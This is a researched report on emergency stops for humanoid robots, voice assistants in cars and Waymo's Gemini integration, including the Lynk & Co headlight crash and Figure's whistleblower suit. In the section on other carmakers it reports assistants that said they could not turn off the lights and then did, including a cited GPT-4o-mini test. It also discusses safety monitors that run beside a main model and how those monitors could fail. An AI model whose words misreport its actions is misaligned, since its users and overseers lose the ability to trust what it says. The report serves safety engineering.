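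A button on the robot's back would have helped in Cupertino, where an employee was already standing behind it. In Beijing, the robot had landed on its back, so the button would have been underneath it. The same goes for the X2's power button and battery. A humanoid can fall in any direction, so it needs either a second button on its front or a wireless stop that doesn't share the main remote's connection.

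### Who is supposed to know how to stop it

AgiBot requires every operator to be trained, including in how to respond to an emergency. Nobody has reported what training Haidilao's staff had, or whether the person who usually ran the robot was on shift. But waiters and guests are the people most likely to be within reach when something goes wrong with a restaurant robot, and they have probably never seen its manual. Boran argues that switching off such a robot must be obvious, immediate and practised, and must not depend on one employee's phone.

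Training would probably have helped in Cupertino, where the robot could evidently still be stopped. The engineers in Beijing struggled even though they presumably knew their robot far better than a waiter would. When the only quick way to stop a robot depends on a connection, an expert who loses that connection can do little more than a bystander.

Staff also had to pull a humanoid away by hand at a sports meet at Xi'an Eurasia University after it drew a student into an unexpected hug on stage (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*). Three publicised incidents are weak evidence of how often this happens, because robots that stop when they should don't make the news. But they suggest that people will grab a robot if they have no other way to stop it within reach, even if the manual forbids it.

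One argument against giving everyone a stop button is that guests would press it for fun, and each press could make a 35-kilogram robot like the X2 collapse onto somebody's feet. As a compromise, bystanders could have a large button that ends the routine and leaves the robot standing still and balanced, while a trained operator carries the control that makes it collapse. The bystanders' button would not qualify as an emergency stop, but it would have been enough to end a dance that had merely started in the wrong place.

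A restaurant can test whether its staff can stop the robot without waiting for the manufacturer. Before opening time, it could hang the robot from a support frame, start its most vigorous dance, and ask a waiter who has never operated it to stop it. If that takes close to a minute, the robot shouldn't perform near diners unless someone who can stop it is nearby, holding the controller.

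## Emergency stops on humanoids from Figure, 1X and their competitors

Figure and 1X want to sell or lease humanoids to private homes, where a trained person will rarely be in the room. A restaurant, by contrast, can keep a humanoid away from its tables and put a trained person beside it. Both companies' robots take spoken orders, but neither company has published much about how someone would stop one in an emergency. Cutting the power isn't a good way to do it, because a humanoid without power falls over. The international standard that should set out a better way will probably not appear before mid-2028.

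### Figure's move from OpenAI's models to its own

In a 2024 video, someone asked the robot Figure 01 for something to eat, and it handed over an apple. The forum thread *OpenAI ChatGPT + Robot = Figure 01* quotes Figure's announcement that OpenAI's models supplied the "high-level visual and language intelligence" and Figure's own neural networks produced the movements. A technical description that Babi reposted includes a third component, which kept the robot balanced.

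| Part | What it did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Interpreted speech and camera images and made a plan |
| Figure's movement networks | Turned camera images into wrist positions and finger angles |
| Whole-body controller | Kept the robot stable |

Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, confirmed that nobody was operating the robot remotely and that the video played at normal speed, according to New Atlas.

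The Decoder reports that the movement networks took in 10 images a second and issued 200 commands a second. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 10 centimetres between two images, so the networks could in principle react to a person reaching in long before anyone finished saying "stop". OpenAI's models were too far removed from motor control to react this way, so they could protect people mainly by refusing a bad request or choosing a safer plan.

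The partnership ended after about a year. Adcock said that language models had become a smaller problem than controlling a robot at high speed. Figure replaced OpenAI's models with Helix, its own vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken instructions into movement. Helix runs on the robot and has controlled its whole body since January 2026.

A robot that runs the model on board doesn't depend on a cloud service, so switching off the Wi-Fi may not stop it. The larger change is to the software check between the language model and the motors. On a robot dog with 24 motion functions, the check can compare each call with a list. If the model produces a stream of joint movements instead, there may be no named function to compare. The check can still limit how fast a joint turns or how hard it pushes, but it can't easily tell from the angle of a wrist whether the robot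 is offering someone a knife by the handle or by the blade.

Helix is still unreliable in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026, Figure reported that version 2.5 had completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 homes it had not trained in (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Leader spotlight*, 2026). Most failures at chores are probably harmless, but a robot that stalls while carrying a pan of hot oil needs somebody nearby who knows how to stop it without making it fall.

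Figure lists several features that suit its current robot, Figure 03, to the home, including textile coverings, a safer battery and a better audio system for voice. But the company doesn't appear to have described an emergency stop for this robot, or said where the control is, whether the robot stays upright after someone uses it, or whether a spoken "stop" interrupts Helix.

In early 2025, Figure announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety. According to Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots*, the centre was to test the robots' stability, navigation and ability to detect people. Robert Gruendel, a safety engineer from Amazon's robotics division, headed it. Figure dismissed him in September 2025.

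### What the former safety chief alleges

Gruendel sued Figure in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure retaliated against him for warning executives about the robots. What follows is his account, which Figure rejects.

Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. In July 2025, he measured how hard the Figure 02 could hit. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the force was allegedly twenty times the threshold of pain and, by Gruendel's calculation, more than twice what is needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a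 refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the steel door. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) describes another alleged incident, in which a robot came within about 60 centimetres of kicking a person in the head.

Gruendel says he tried to get an emergency stop button added to protect employees who worked near the robots, and that Figure at first cooperated and then more or less abandoned the effort. Mike Kalil lists the removal of the stop's certification among the complaints, and DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, mentions a recommendation to maintain a certified stop. Figure's robots may still have had a working button, but without certification, employees would have had to take the company's word for how reliable it was. Gruendel also alleges that Figure removed a separate physical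 safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

Even a certified button would not have prevented the punch. Under the earlier assumptions, a person with a thumb on the button needs about 0.3 seconds to stop a robot, and a hand moving at only 2 m/s travels 60 centimetres in that time, most of an arm's length. Only limits on speed and force, or enough distance, can protect someone from the first blow, although the button can prevent a second. If Gruendel's measurements are right, the robot could exceed any sensible limit for working beside people.

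Figure told CNBC that it had fired Gruendel for poor performance and that it would discredit his allegations in court. Gruendel says that he received a raise of $10,000 a year shortly after the impact tests, and that Figure explained his dismissal on 2 September as a change in business direction, neither of which fits well with poor performance. His public praise of Figure's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn on 30 June is some evidence for the company's side, but the post was about the battery and he wrote it before the impact tests.

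A trial may not settle how dangerous the robots were. DDG explains that one of the California laws in the case protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, so Gruendel could win without proving that each warning was correct. Another creates a presumption of retaliation if an employee is dismissed within 90 days of a complaint, though Figure can try to rebut it. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel wants a jury trial and punitive damages.

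Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that none of the claims had been tested at trial by early December 2026. Adcock said in November that Figure has well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff, so any shortcomings in its stops would now affect far more people than in 2025. He has also said that Figure will sell to consumers only once it has proven that the robots are safe and reliable, but the company hasn't said who would judge that.

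### What 1X says about NEO

1X tries to make its home robot, NEO, less dangerous by making it light and soft. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, according to The Robot Report, less than half as much as the 70-kilogram Figure 02. It has a soft body made of polymer lattice, and its motors pull on tendons, which 1X says produces the low-energy movements a home requires. The company planned to start US deliveries in 2026.

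Owners control NEO mainly by voice, and 1X advertises that they can reach all of its features this way, without a device. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely, which 1X's *NEO* calls Scheduled Expert Mode. The owner must consent to each session. The employees wear virtual reality headsets, and the sessions also provide training data for NEO's neural network, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

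Several people may therefore be able to stop NEO, but each method leaves an important question open:

| Who | How they control NEO | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the room | Voice | Whether "stop" works at any moment and for any speaker |
| The owner, from anywhere | Phone app or headset | Whether the app has a stop that works without the internet |
| A 1X employee | Remote session at a set time | What NEO does if the session drops |
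| A child or guest who can't make NEO hear | Unknown | Whether the robot has a physical stop |

A remote employee can be a useful safeguard because they may notice that NEO is about to put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. But the employee is connected only during the booked session, so there may be nobody at 1X watching when NEO works by itself. Even during the session, the employee sees the room mostly from the robot's position and could miss a toddler behind it. If the connection drops, NEO still has to stay balanced and decide what to do with whatever it is holding.

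1X also hasn't made clear whom the robot obeys if the owner says "stop" while an employee is guiding it. The person in the room should always take priority, because they can see more and are the one the robot could hurt.

NEO's published specifications give its strength but no limit on the force it may use against a person. According to The Robot Report, NEO can lift about 70 kilograms, more than twice its own weight. Lifting that much takes roughly 690 newtons. NEO may well be unable to deliver that force in every direction, and 1X may limit it in software, but a soft body isn't enough protection from a robot this strong. Padding spreads out a brief impact but does much less for someone the robot is pressing against a wall, because the pressure continues until the motors stop pushing. That person needs a stop that relaxes the arms, since one that freezes every joint would keep them trapped.

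1X doesn't appear to have published a force limit, a stopping time or a description of a physical emergency stop for NEO. Failure First's *1X Technologies*, an entry in a directory of robot companies, notes that 1X has no public safety white paper. 1X may have done safety testing privately, but a family deciding whether to let NEO near a baby can't check the results. If Gruendel is right, Figure's employees were in roughly the same situation.

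### How to stop a machine that has to balance

A walking humanoid can't stop by freezing. Its body is still moving forward, so it has to put a foot far enough ahead to absorb the movement. If one treats the robot as a single weight on a light leg, that distance is roughly

$$x = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $h$ the height of its centre of mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). For an adult-sized robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor (a guess), walking at 1 m/s, the foot has to land about 30 centimetres ahead. At 2 m/s, it is 60 centimetres. If there is a stair edge or a sleeping dog in that spot, the robot needs another way to recover or it will fall.

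To stop gently, a humanoid therefore takes one or more steps to lose speed, stands still, lowers itself to a stable position and only then turns off its motors. Spot similarly sits before losing power, and both robots need a fallback in case the locomotion controller has failed.

Neura Robotics, a German company, has designed an emergency stop for its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1. If a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot first tries to recover its balance, founder David Reger told a reporter at the Automate trade show in Chicago, according to Mint. If it can't, he said, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

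This would be safer than toppling. When a rigid pole of length $L$ tips over from its base, its top hits the floor at $\sqrt{3gL}$. For a humanoid 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h, and the head could land up to 1.7 metres away in any direction. A robot that folds at the knees and hips comes down mostly where it stood, and its joints can absorb some of the energy. It could still crush the foot of somebody standing against it.

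The only evidence so far is Reger's description. A controlled collapse also depends on the remaining joints. A knee that goes limp may fold by itself, but one locked straight could act as a prop and tip the robot sideways. Neura would need to show that 4NE1 can collapse in a controlled way with different failed joints, while turning, and while carrying a heavy box.

Other makers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, mounts long arms on a wheeled base that also holds the battery and electronics, which lowers the robot's center of gravity. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the same reporter that the robot "will not fall". If so, cutting the power is again a reasonable emergency stop, provided that brakes or another mechanism keep the arms from dropping what they hold. However, wheeled robots generally can't climb stairs, which matters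 more in a house than in a warehouse.

### Safety systems on the robot and around it

All these methods need a way to determine when the robot should stop. At the same trade show, in June 2026, the chip company Nvidia announced a safety system for humanoids as part of a framework called Halos. The system interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops the robot when conditions aren't safe. Amit Goel, Nvidia's senior director of robotics and edge-AI ecosystem, described it as a "safety brain" that runs beside the "functional brain" and communicates with it often, according to Mint.

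If Helix or a similar model misjudges where a person's hand is, a second system with its own view of the situation might catch the error. This is better than relying on the main model to notice its own mistakes. According to Business Report, Nvidia combines computing on the robot with sensors outside it, so that one system can override another that has misread the situation. Nvidia's Halos also covers testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and it borrows heavily from the company's work on self-driving cars.

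How much protection this adds depends on how separate the two systems are. If both use the same camera, a smear on the lens can blind both. If they share a computer, an intruder or a crash might disable both, as flaws in Unitree's G1 showed with its chat service and locomotion controller. Goel's point that the two need to exchange a lot of information is sensible, because a safety system that receives the robot's plan to lift a box can distinguish that movement from a fault. But each extra connection is another way for one system to disrupt the other. Nvidia could reduce the risk by giving the safety system its own processor, power supply and at least one sensor, and by preventing the main system from accessing the safety software.

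The safety system can also trigger a stop when there is no danger. An unnecessary stop interrupts an industrial arm's production for a few minutes, but it could make a humanoid in mid-stride fall. Giving the system several possible responses, such as slowing down, stepping back or standing still, is a better solution than making it less sensitive, which designers will be tempted to do. The robot would then collapse only when nothing else works.

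Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company, also relies on equipment outside the robot. Its controllers and software combine information from several sources, which can include cameras and sensors around a workspace. Its chief executive, Samuel Reeves, gives the example of telling a robot where a person is and what pose they are in, reliably enough for the robot to base a safety decision on it.

A ceiling camera can see someone behind a shelf when the robot's own cameras can't, but the information has to reach the robot. A humanoid that relies on it should slow down or stop if the messages cease, as with any keepalive signal. Installing and maintaining the equipment in every room is practical in a warehouse, but few families would accept it.

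| Safeguard | Where it runs | What must work |
|---|---|---|
| Neura's controlled collapse | On the robot | Fault detection and enough working joints |
| Nvidia's Halos | On the robot, with sensors outside it | The safety computer, its sensors and a safe way to stop |
| Fort Robotics' controllers | Largely in the workspace | The sensors, the controller and the link to the robot |
| Dexmate's heavy wheeled base | On the robot | Nothing electronic, as far as staying upright goes |
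| A cage | In the workspace | The walls and a locked door |

A physical barrier is the simplest of these safeguards and probably the most reliable. Agility, an Oregon company whose humanoids already work at a car-parts factory, keeps them behind Plexiglas.

### What the rules will require

ISO is developing the first international safety standard for robots that have to balance. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards don't fit these robots because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industry. The expert panel expects to publish the new standard by mid-2028, according to Mint, and its requirements may change considerably before then.

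ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will leave out many of the robots that have caused concern. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't apply in restaurant dining rooms, on trade-show stages or in living rooms. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, which would probably include a humanoid driven with a handheld controller. For household robots, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots. A second part of the new standard will cover installing these robots at a particular site.

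In the European Union, the law will change sooner. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Several of its requirements bear directly on humanoids:

- Machinery needs an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly, and the stop must not create additional risks. There is an exception for machines on which such a device would not reduce the risk.
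- Losing a wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, where the risks call for it.
- A machine whose behaviour develops through learning must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it.

A maker might use the exception in the first point to leave out a stop button, arguing that pressing it would make a humanoid fall and so would not make it safer. That would be a poor reason to provide no stop, since the maker could build one that halts the robot on its feet or lowers it to the floor. The last point may affect systems such as Halos if they use machine learning to decide when a person is in danger, although a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory may not count as self-evolving.

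It is also unclear how the regulation will apply to a robot like NEO. The regulation isn't limited to factories, but it excludes some household appliances that other EU product laws cover, and lawyers could disagree about whether a humanoid that does the laundry is one of those appliances.

Between January 2027 and mid-2028, makers will have to meet the EU's requirements without a dedicated standard for doing so. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that European committees plan to adopt the ISO text as a European standard. Until then, each company has to justify the safety of its own stop, so two humanoids with very different stops could both be on sale.

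### Whether to wait for certified stops

The strongest reason to wait is that the robots are becoming heavy enough to kill someone by falling. Some now approach 90 kilograms. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace* reports that Melonee Wise, then chief technology officer of Agility, said that many humanoids, including Tesla's Optimus, had no easy stop, that this violated the safety standard, and that many companies weren't interested in it. Wise was talking about competitors, but the complaint against Figure alleges much the same attitude within the company. If its allegations are true, they also show that interim safeguards are weak because the company that chose them can quietly drop them.

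Makers reply that they know of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots with arms, argues for keeping the risks in perspective, since his robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. Wei Ding of Noble Machines, which is developing a humanoid for construction sites and mines, points out that people work close to toxic chemicals and heavy machinery. If a robot can take over such a job, a two-year delay means two more years of injuries to workers.

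Ding's argument applies to a mine but not to a kitchen. The safety record is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because most humanoids have worked behind barriers, among trained staff or in short demonstrations. Even if humanoids had operated for 10,000 robot-years without a serious injury, which is probably a generous estimate, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 10,000 robots a year (the usual 95% upper limit when no injuries have been recorded). Morgan Stanley's researchers expect a billion humanoids by 2050, which at that rate would seriously injure about 300,000 people a year.

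The ISO standard won't cover homes, so makers could also rightly argue that waiting for it would do little there, but this gap is a reason for more caution in homes. Until certified stops exist, a factory can use a cage, a rope or a trained supervisor, which protect people even if the robot's software fails. A family can't reasonably do any of this, so a home robot's own stops and force limits have to be good enough from the first day. 1X and Figure could make it much easier to judge whether they are by publishing how much force their robots can exert on a person, how far they travel after a stop and what happens when the connection fails, and by letting an outside laboratory check the numbers before any robot goes into a home with children.

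## How a voice command switched off a Lynk & Co car's headlights

A car is easier to stop than a humanoid because it doesn't need its motors to stay upright, but its driver has to be able to see the road. On 25 February 2026, a driver on an unlit highway in Guangxi, China, asked a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV, to turn off its reading lights. The headlights went out too. The driver asked several times for the car to turn them back on, but they stayed off, and the car hit the guardrail. No one was hurt.

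The evidence is unusually good for this kind of incident. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, cites a dashcam video and confirmation from Mu Jun, an executive at Lynk & Co's sales company. Some details remain uncertain. HK01's *領克語音識別錯熄全車燈光* puts the crash in the early hours of 25 February, but Mu Jun said it happened on the night of 25 February. Most accounts say the driver gave the command, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) says a passenger did.

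### A misread request and a missing rule

According to HK01, the driver said the wake phrase and then "turn off all reading lights", but the car carried out "turn off all lights". The second failure was that the car had no rule to prevent a spoken request from turning off the headlights on a highway at night.

Lynk & Co can make the first failure rarer but can't eliminate it. Suppose the owners of a million cars each make one spoken request about lights a week, and the software turns one in 100,000 of those requests into "all lights off". Ten cars a week would then lose their lights, though some would be parked or driving in daylight. Zhang Xiang, who heads an association of vehicle engineers, told Global Times that voice recognition may need another five to ten years or longer to mature (*Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue*, 2026).

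A rule against switching off a moving car's headlights needs only the car's gear and speed, which the car already measures, and it works whatever caused the bad command. It also covers commands that the software hears correctly. A passenger who says "turn off all the lights" probably means the cabin lights, and better speech recognition would only make the car more likely to turn off the headlights too.

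Zhang called the incident a stage in the development of smart cars, not a failure of product quality. That is hard to accept, because owners of other Lynk & Co models told Gasgoo that their cars would not turn off the headlights by voice while in Drive. Somebody at the company had evidently thought of this safeguard, but the Z20 didn't have it.

### Was it a large language model?

Lynk & Co didn't say in its apology what kind of software interpreted the request, or whether it ran in the car or on a server, and both are still unknown. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* gives the name of the Z20's cockpit software as LYNK Flyme Auto. As Ismail mentions, many carmakers now use AI to interpret speech, but that doesn't establish whether this car does.

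The assistant's replies also don't show whether it used a language model. When the driver asked it to turn the headlights back on, it said it couldn't do that yet. This sounds like the stock reply of an older system that matches speech against a list of commands, but an assistant built on a language model could give the same answer if it had no suitable function to call.

A good language model would probably have been less likely to miss the word "reading". It would also accept many more ways of asking to turn off the lights, including some that no tester had tried. With or without such a model, the language layer could call a function that turned off the headlights at speed, and Lynk & Co could have prevented that without knowing how the speech software worked.

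It is also unclear what the assistant does without a connection. If a server interpreted the speech, a driver in a tunnel or a remote valley might be unable to turn on the lights by voice.

### Why asking again did not bring the lights back

The driver tried to override the mistake by voice, using the same microphone and speech software that had just made it. HK01 reports that the software failed to recognise one of the orders because the driver spoke too fast. People tend to speak fast when they are frightened, so a spoken override is less reliable in an emergency.

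Voice control is also slow. The car's speed isn't public, but at 100 km/h it would cover about 28 metres a second. If saying the wake phrase, giving the order and hearing the reply takes four seconds (a guess), the car travels about 111 metres in the dark during each attempt. A driver who braked hard instead would stop after about 106 metres, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s². Some commenters quoted by HK01 blamed the driver for reacting too slowly. Braking at once might have prevented the crash, but it isn't obviously safe on a highway, particularly since Sing Tao Headline's *领克汽车致歉* (2026) reports that the tail lights had also gone out.

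The driver needed a physical switch for the headlights. *駕駛喊「關閱讀燈」 領克語音系統竟滅大燈…撞車了*, an article from the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, reports that, according to owners, the Z20 has a stalk for the wipers and some of the lights, but no physical headlight switch. To turn the headlights on or off by hand, the driver has to find a menu on the touchscreen. At highway speed, with nothing visible through the windscreen, that is hardly better than talking to the assistant.

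There may have been a quicker way to turn the headlights back on. Lynk & Co owners told Gasgoo that they had noticed the flaw long before the crash, and that pulling and holding the high-beam lever forces the lights back on. They then had to restart the system to get normal control back. Gasgoo doesn't say which model they drove, so this might not work on a Z20. If it does, the driver could have used it but apparently didn't know about it.

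Lei Wen, a lawyer interviewed by Gasgoo, said that a manufacturer could bear full liability if it hid the physical controls or designed them unreasonably, and also failed to explain them. Clear instructions might reduce its liability, but a trick that circulates among experienced owners would presumably not count as instructions.

### The update and the rule it added

Mu Jun apologised on 26 February, within about a day of the crash, and announced that Lynk & Co had sent out an update over the internet. With the update, a driver can turn off the headlights of a moving car only by hand.

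This is a state-dependent permission. Lynk & Co hasn't published the details, but a cautious version would handle "turn off all lights" like this:

| State of the car | Cabin lights | Exterior lights | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, with the selector in P | Off | Off | Confirms |
| Standing in D, for example at a red light | Off | Stay on | Explains that the car must be in P |
| Moving | Off | Stay on | Explains that the car must be in P |
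| Gear or speed signal missing | Off | Stay on | Explains that it can't confirm the car is parked |

A rule based on speed alone would miss the case in the second row. A car waiting at a red light has a speed of zero, so a passenger could turn off its headlights just before it pulls away. Mu Jun's announcement covers a car "in motion", so it is unclear whether a Z20 stopped at a red light would still obey the command.

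The rule applies only to turning lights off. A request to turn the headlights on should work in every state, since turning them on by mistake is rarely dangerous. Gasgoo suggests that a car could also check whether it is day or night, but that would add a sensor that can fail and require exceptions for tunnels. Few people have a good reason to turn off their headlights by voice while driving, even in daylight, and those who do can turn them off by hand.

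The safest place for the rule is in the car, at the last step before the lamps, where it applies to the order "exterior lights off" rather than the sentence that led to it. The language layer then can't bypass the rule, even if it misinterprets a request. The same reasoning supports keeping obstacle avoidance out of the language layer's control on a robot dog, and letting an assistant in a driverless car only request a pullover.

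The update fixes the more serious of the two failures, but the Z20 still has no physical headlight switch. "By hand" presumably still means using the touchscreen menu, so if the cockpit software freezes, the driver may lose both voice and manual control of the headlights. Mu Jun didn't say whether the assistant now understands a hurried request to turn the lights on.

Industry insiders told Global Times that sending a fix within a day is much faster than recalling cars to a workshop. But that speed leaves little time for testing, and the fix protects only the cars that have installed it. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* says that the Z20 is sold in Europe as the Lynk & Co 02, and that it is unclear whether cars outside China had the same fault.

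### What owners of other cars found

After the crash, owners of other brands began testing their own cars. One tested a 007 from Zeekr, a brand in the same group as Lynk & Co, while the car was stationary in Drive with its headlights on automatic. According to 世界新聞網, the car refused the command "turn off the headlights" and said it couldn't do that by voice in its current state. The owner then said "turn off all car lights", and every light went out. Pushing the light stalk forward did nothing, and the owner had to pull it back to turn on the high beams.

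Zeekr had therefore already written a rule, but it apparently depended on how the request was worded. The software probably treated "the headlights" and "all car lights" as two separate orders and had a check only for the first. It recognized the words correctly, so perfect speech recognition wouldn't have helped. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports the same fault in the Zeekr 001.

A Deepal car's assistant replied that the owner had to turn off the lights by hand, but turned them off anyway. Deepal is a brand of Changan, a different carmaker, so the problem wasn't confined to one group's software. In tests by Bajrami and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini did much the same with an order to walk. Anyone who checks only what such a system says will miss this kind of failure.

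| Brand | What owners reported | What the maker said |
|---|---|---|
| Zeekr | Refused "turn off the headlights" but obeyed "turn off all car lights" | A few vague commands could turn off exterior lights by mistake; fixed |
| Deepal | Said it couldn't turn off the lights, then did | An isolated bug; fixed by an update |
| Tesla | Told the driver to park before turning off the headlights | No statement reported |
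| Xiaomi | Told the driver to shift to P first | No statement reported |
| XPeng | Allowed it only through a shortcut that the owner had set up | Drivers must turn off low beams by hand |

The XPeng entry comes from Internet Info Agency's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026). The quoted Tesla and Xiaomi refusals were answers to a request about the headlights specifically, which the Zeekr also refused. They don't show what a Tesla or a Xiaomi would have done with "turn off all lights", so the comparison favours them less than the praise from several Chinese outlets suggests. The tests were also informal and covered only a few cars, possibly with different software versions.

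Zeekr now lets its cars turn off exterior lights by voice only when the car is in park and the request is clear, which is a stricter rule than the one Mu Jun described. But the company presents the change mainly as better recognition of vague commands, and says it has deployed it "in the cloud". This could mean that a server does the checking, in which case the rule may not apply to commands that the car handles offline, or just that Zeekr sent the update over the internet. The company has also begun reviewing every function related to driving safety across its models. This review may turn out to be more valuable than the fix, since wipers and defrosters could have the same gap.

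### The rules China has proposed

Chinese regulators were already working on rules for physical controls before the crash. On 12 February 2026, the industry ministry published a draft revision of GB 4094, the mandatory standard for controls and their symbols, meant to let drivers find critical controls by feel (SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026)). heise online's *Chinese government demands buttons and switches for important functions* lists turn signals, hazard lights, the horn and gear selection among the functions covered, but not headlights. Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) still described the revision as a draft in August.

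Two later drafts deal with headlights directly. The industry ministry and three other agencies published the first on 10 October. It would require physical controls for lights, wipers and defrosting even if the car also has virtual ones. 世界新聞網's *中國4部門徵求意見 整治「速成車」 將禁隱藏式門把手* reports that emergency braking and cutting power to the drive system would also need physical controls, with conspicuous markings.

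The same draft would stop passengers from operating the headlights, wipers, doors or bonnet by voice, according to *China drafts new rules for cars* (2026). This would help if Gasgoo is right that a passenger gave the order in the Z20. But the car would have to work out who is speaking, and speech software can get that wrong too. Checking whether the car is in P is more dependable. If the driver gave the order, as most accounts say, a ban on passengers alone would not have prevented the crash.

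The second draft, published on 20 October, would replace GB 4785-2019, the current standard for exterior lighting. It would ban voice commands that turn off exterior lights, whether the car is moving or parked, and any control of those lights by gesture. Wang (2026), in *车灯“炫技”，要有边界了*, points out that drivers could still turn lights on by voice, and that the ban covers only the lamps the standard defines, so reading lights aren't affected. A car that turns on lights by voice would have to show the driver where the manual switch is.

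杭州网's *首次明确:L3级以下车辆禁止安装"小蓝灯"禁用语音手势控制车灯* (2026) connects this rule to an earlier crash in which a voice command turned off a car's lights. A total ban is less flexible than allowing the command only when the car is stationary, but it can't fail because of a wrong gear signal or a badly chosen definition of "moving". Drivers lose only the convenience of turning off a parked car's lights by voice, and most cars can turn off their own lights after the driver leaves.

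Of the two October drafts, the lighting standard would have blocked the voice command in Guangxi, and the physical control requirement would have given the driver a way to undo it. Neither was in force in early December 2026. Comments on the physical control draft closed on 10 November, and it isn't clear whether the ministries have adopted it. Comments on the lighting standard remain open until 19 December. 杭州网 expects the standard to take effect in 2027, while OKDIARIO's *Adiós a las luces con caras y emojis* (2026) gives 2028 as the proposed date.

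Cars already on sale would get more time. Under the first draft, makers of approved models with innovative designs would have until 1 July 2027 to submit their test evidence. If they missed the deadline and the model had safety hazards, they would have to stop production and recall the cars.

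## How far voice assistants reach into driving at Waymo and Tesla

The assistant in the Lynk & Co car turned off the lights, but a person was still driving. Waymo's driverless taxis and many Teslas can steer and brake by themselves, and both now have assistants that run on large language models. If such an assistant can direct the driving software, a misheard sentence could change where the car goes. Waymo lets its assistant request only that the car pull over. Tesla's assistant can already change the destination, and the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised spoken orders such as "turn right here".

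### Who decides where a Waymo stops

In August 2026, Waymo introduced Google's Gemini as an assistant in the Ojai, a vehicle it developed for ride-hailing. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, riders press an icon on the screen and ask for a different temperature, details of their trip or the nearest coffee shop. A separate system, the Waymo Driver, does the driving. Gemini can pass on a spoken request to pull over, but it has no other control over the vehicle's movement or route and no access to real-time driving data.

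Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes Gemini as "entirely" independent of the Waymo Driver. This is slightly exaggerated, because Gemini has to pass pullover requests to the Waymo Driver, but the link is narrow. Without driving data, Gemini can't detect a cyclist coming up on the right or a fire hydrant blocking the kerb. The Waymo Driver therefore presumably determines when and where to stop, although Waymo only implies this.

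This division makes mistakes fairly harmless. If Gemini mishears a remark as a request to pull over, the car should look for a suitable place instead of braking in its lane. The rider loses some time or, at worst, has to wait somewhere unpleasant. If Gemini misses a real request, the rider can still use the screen.

The best description of the on-screen button comes from an earlier prototype. Wong, in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*, published the prototype's instructions in December 2025 after finding them in the code of Waymo's app. Waymo may have changed some of these steps for the Ojai:

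| Way to ask for a stop | What the rider does | What must work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Presses the icon and speaks | Microphone, language model, probably a network, and the Waymo Driver |
| Screen | Opens the cabin controls, taps "Pull over" and confirms | Screen and the Waymo Driver |
| Rider support | Taps the support button and explains the problem | Connection and an employee who answers |

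It is unclear whether a support employee can stop the car directly. Waymo also instructed the prototype to direct riders to 911 in a true emergency, but calling 911 doesn't itself stop the car.

A pullover takes longer than an emergency stop. If the nearest suitable place is 500 metres away and the car is doing 50 km/h, the rider waits 36 seconds. That is acceptable for someone who feels sick, but far too slow for someone who sees the car heading towards a pedestrian. Stopping immediately can also be dangerous, because a car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Designers of humanoid robots face a similar dilemma.

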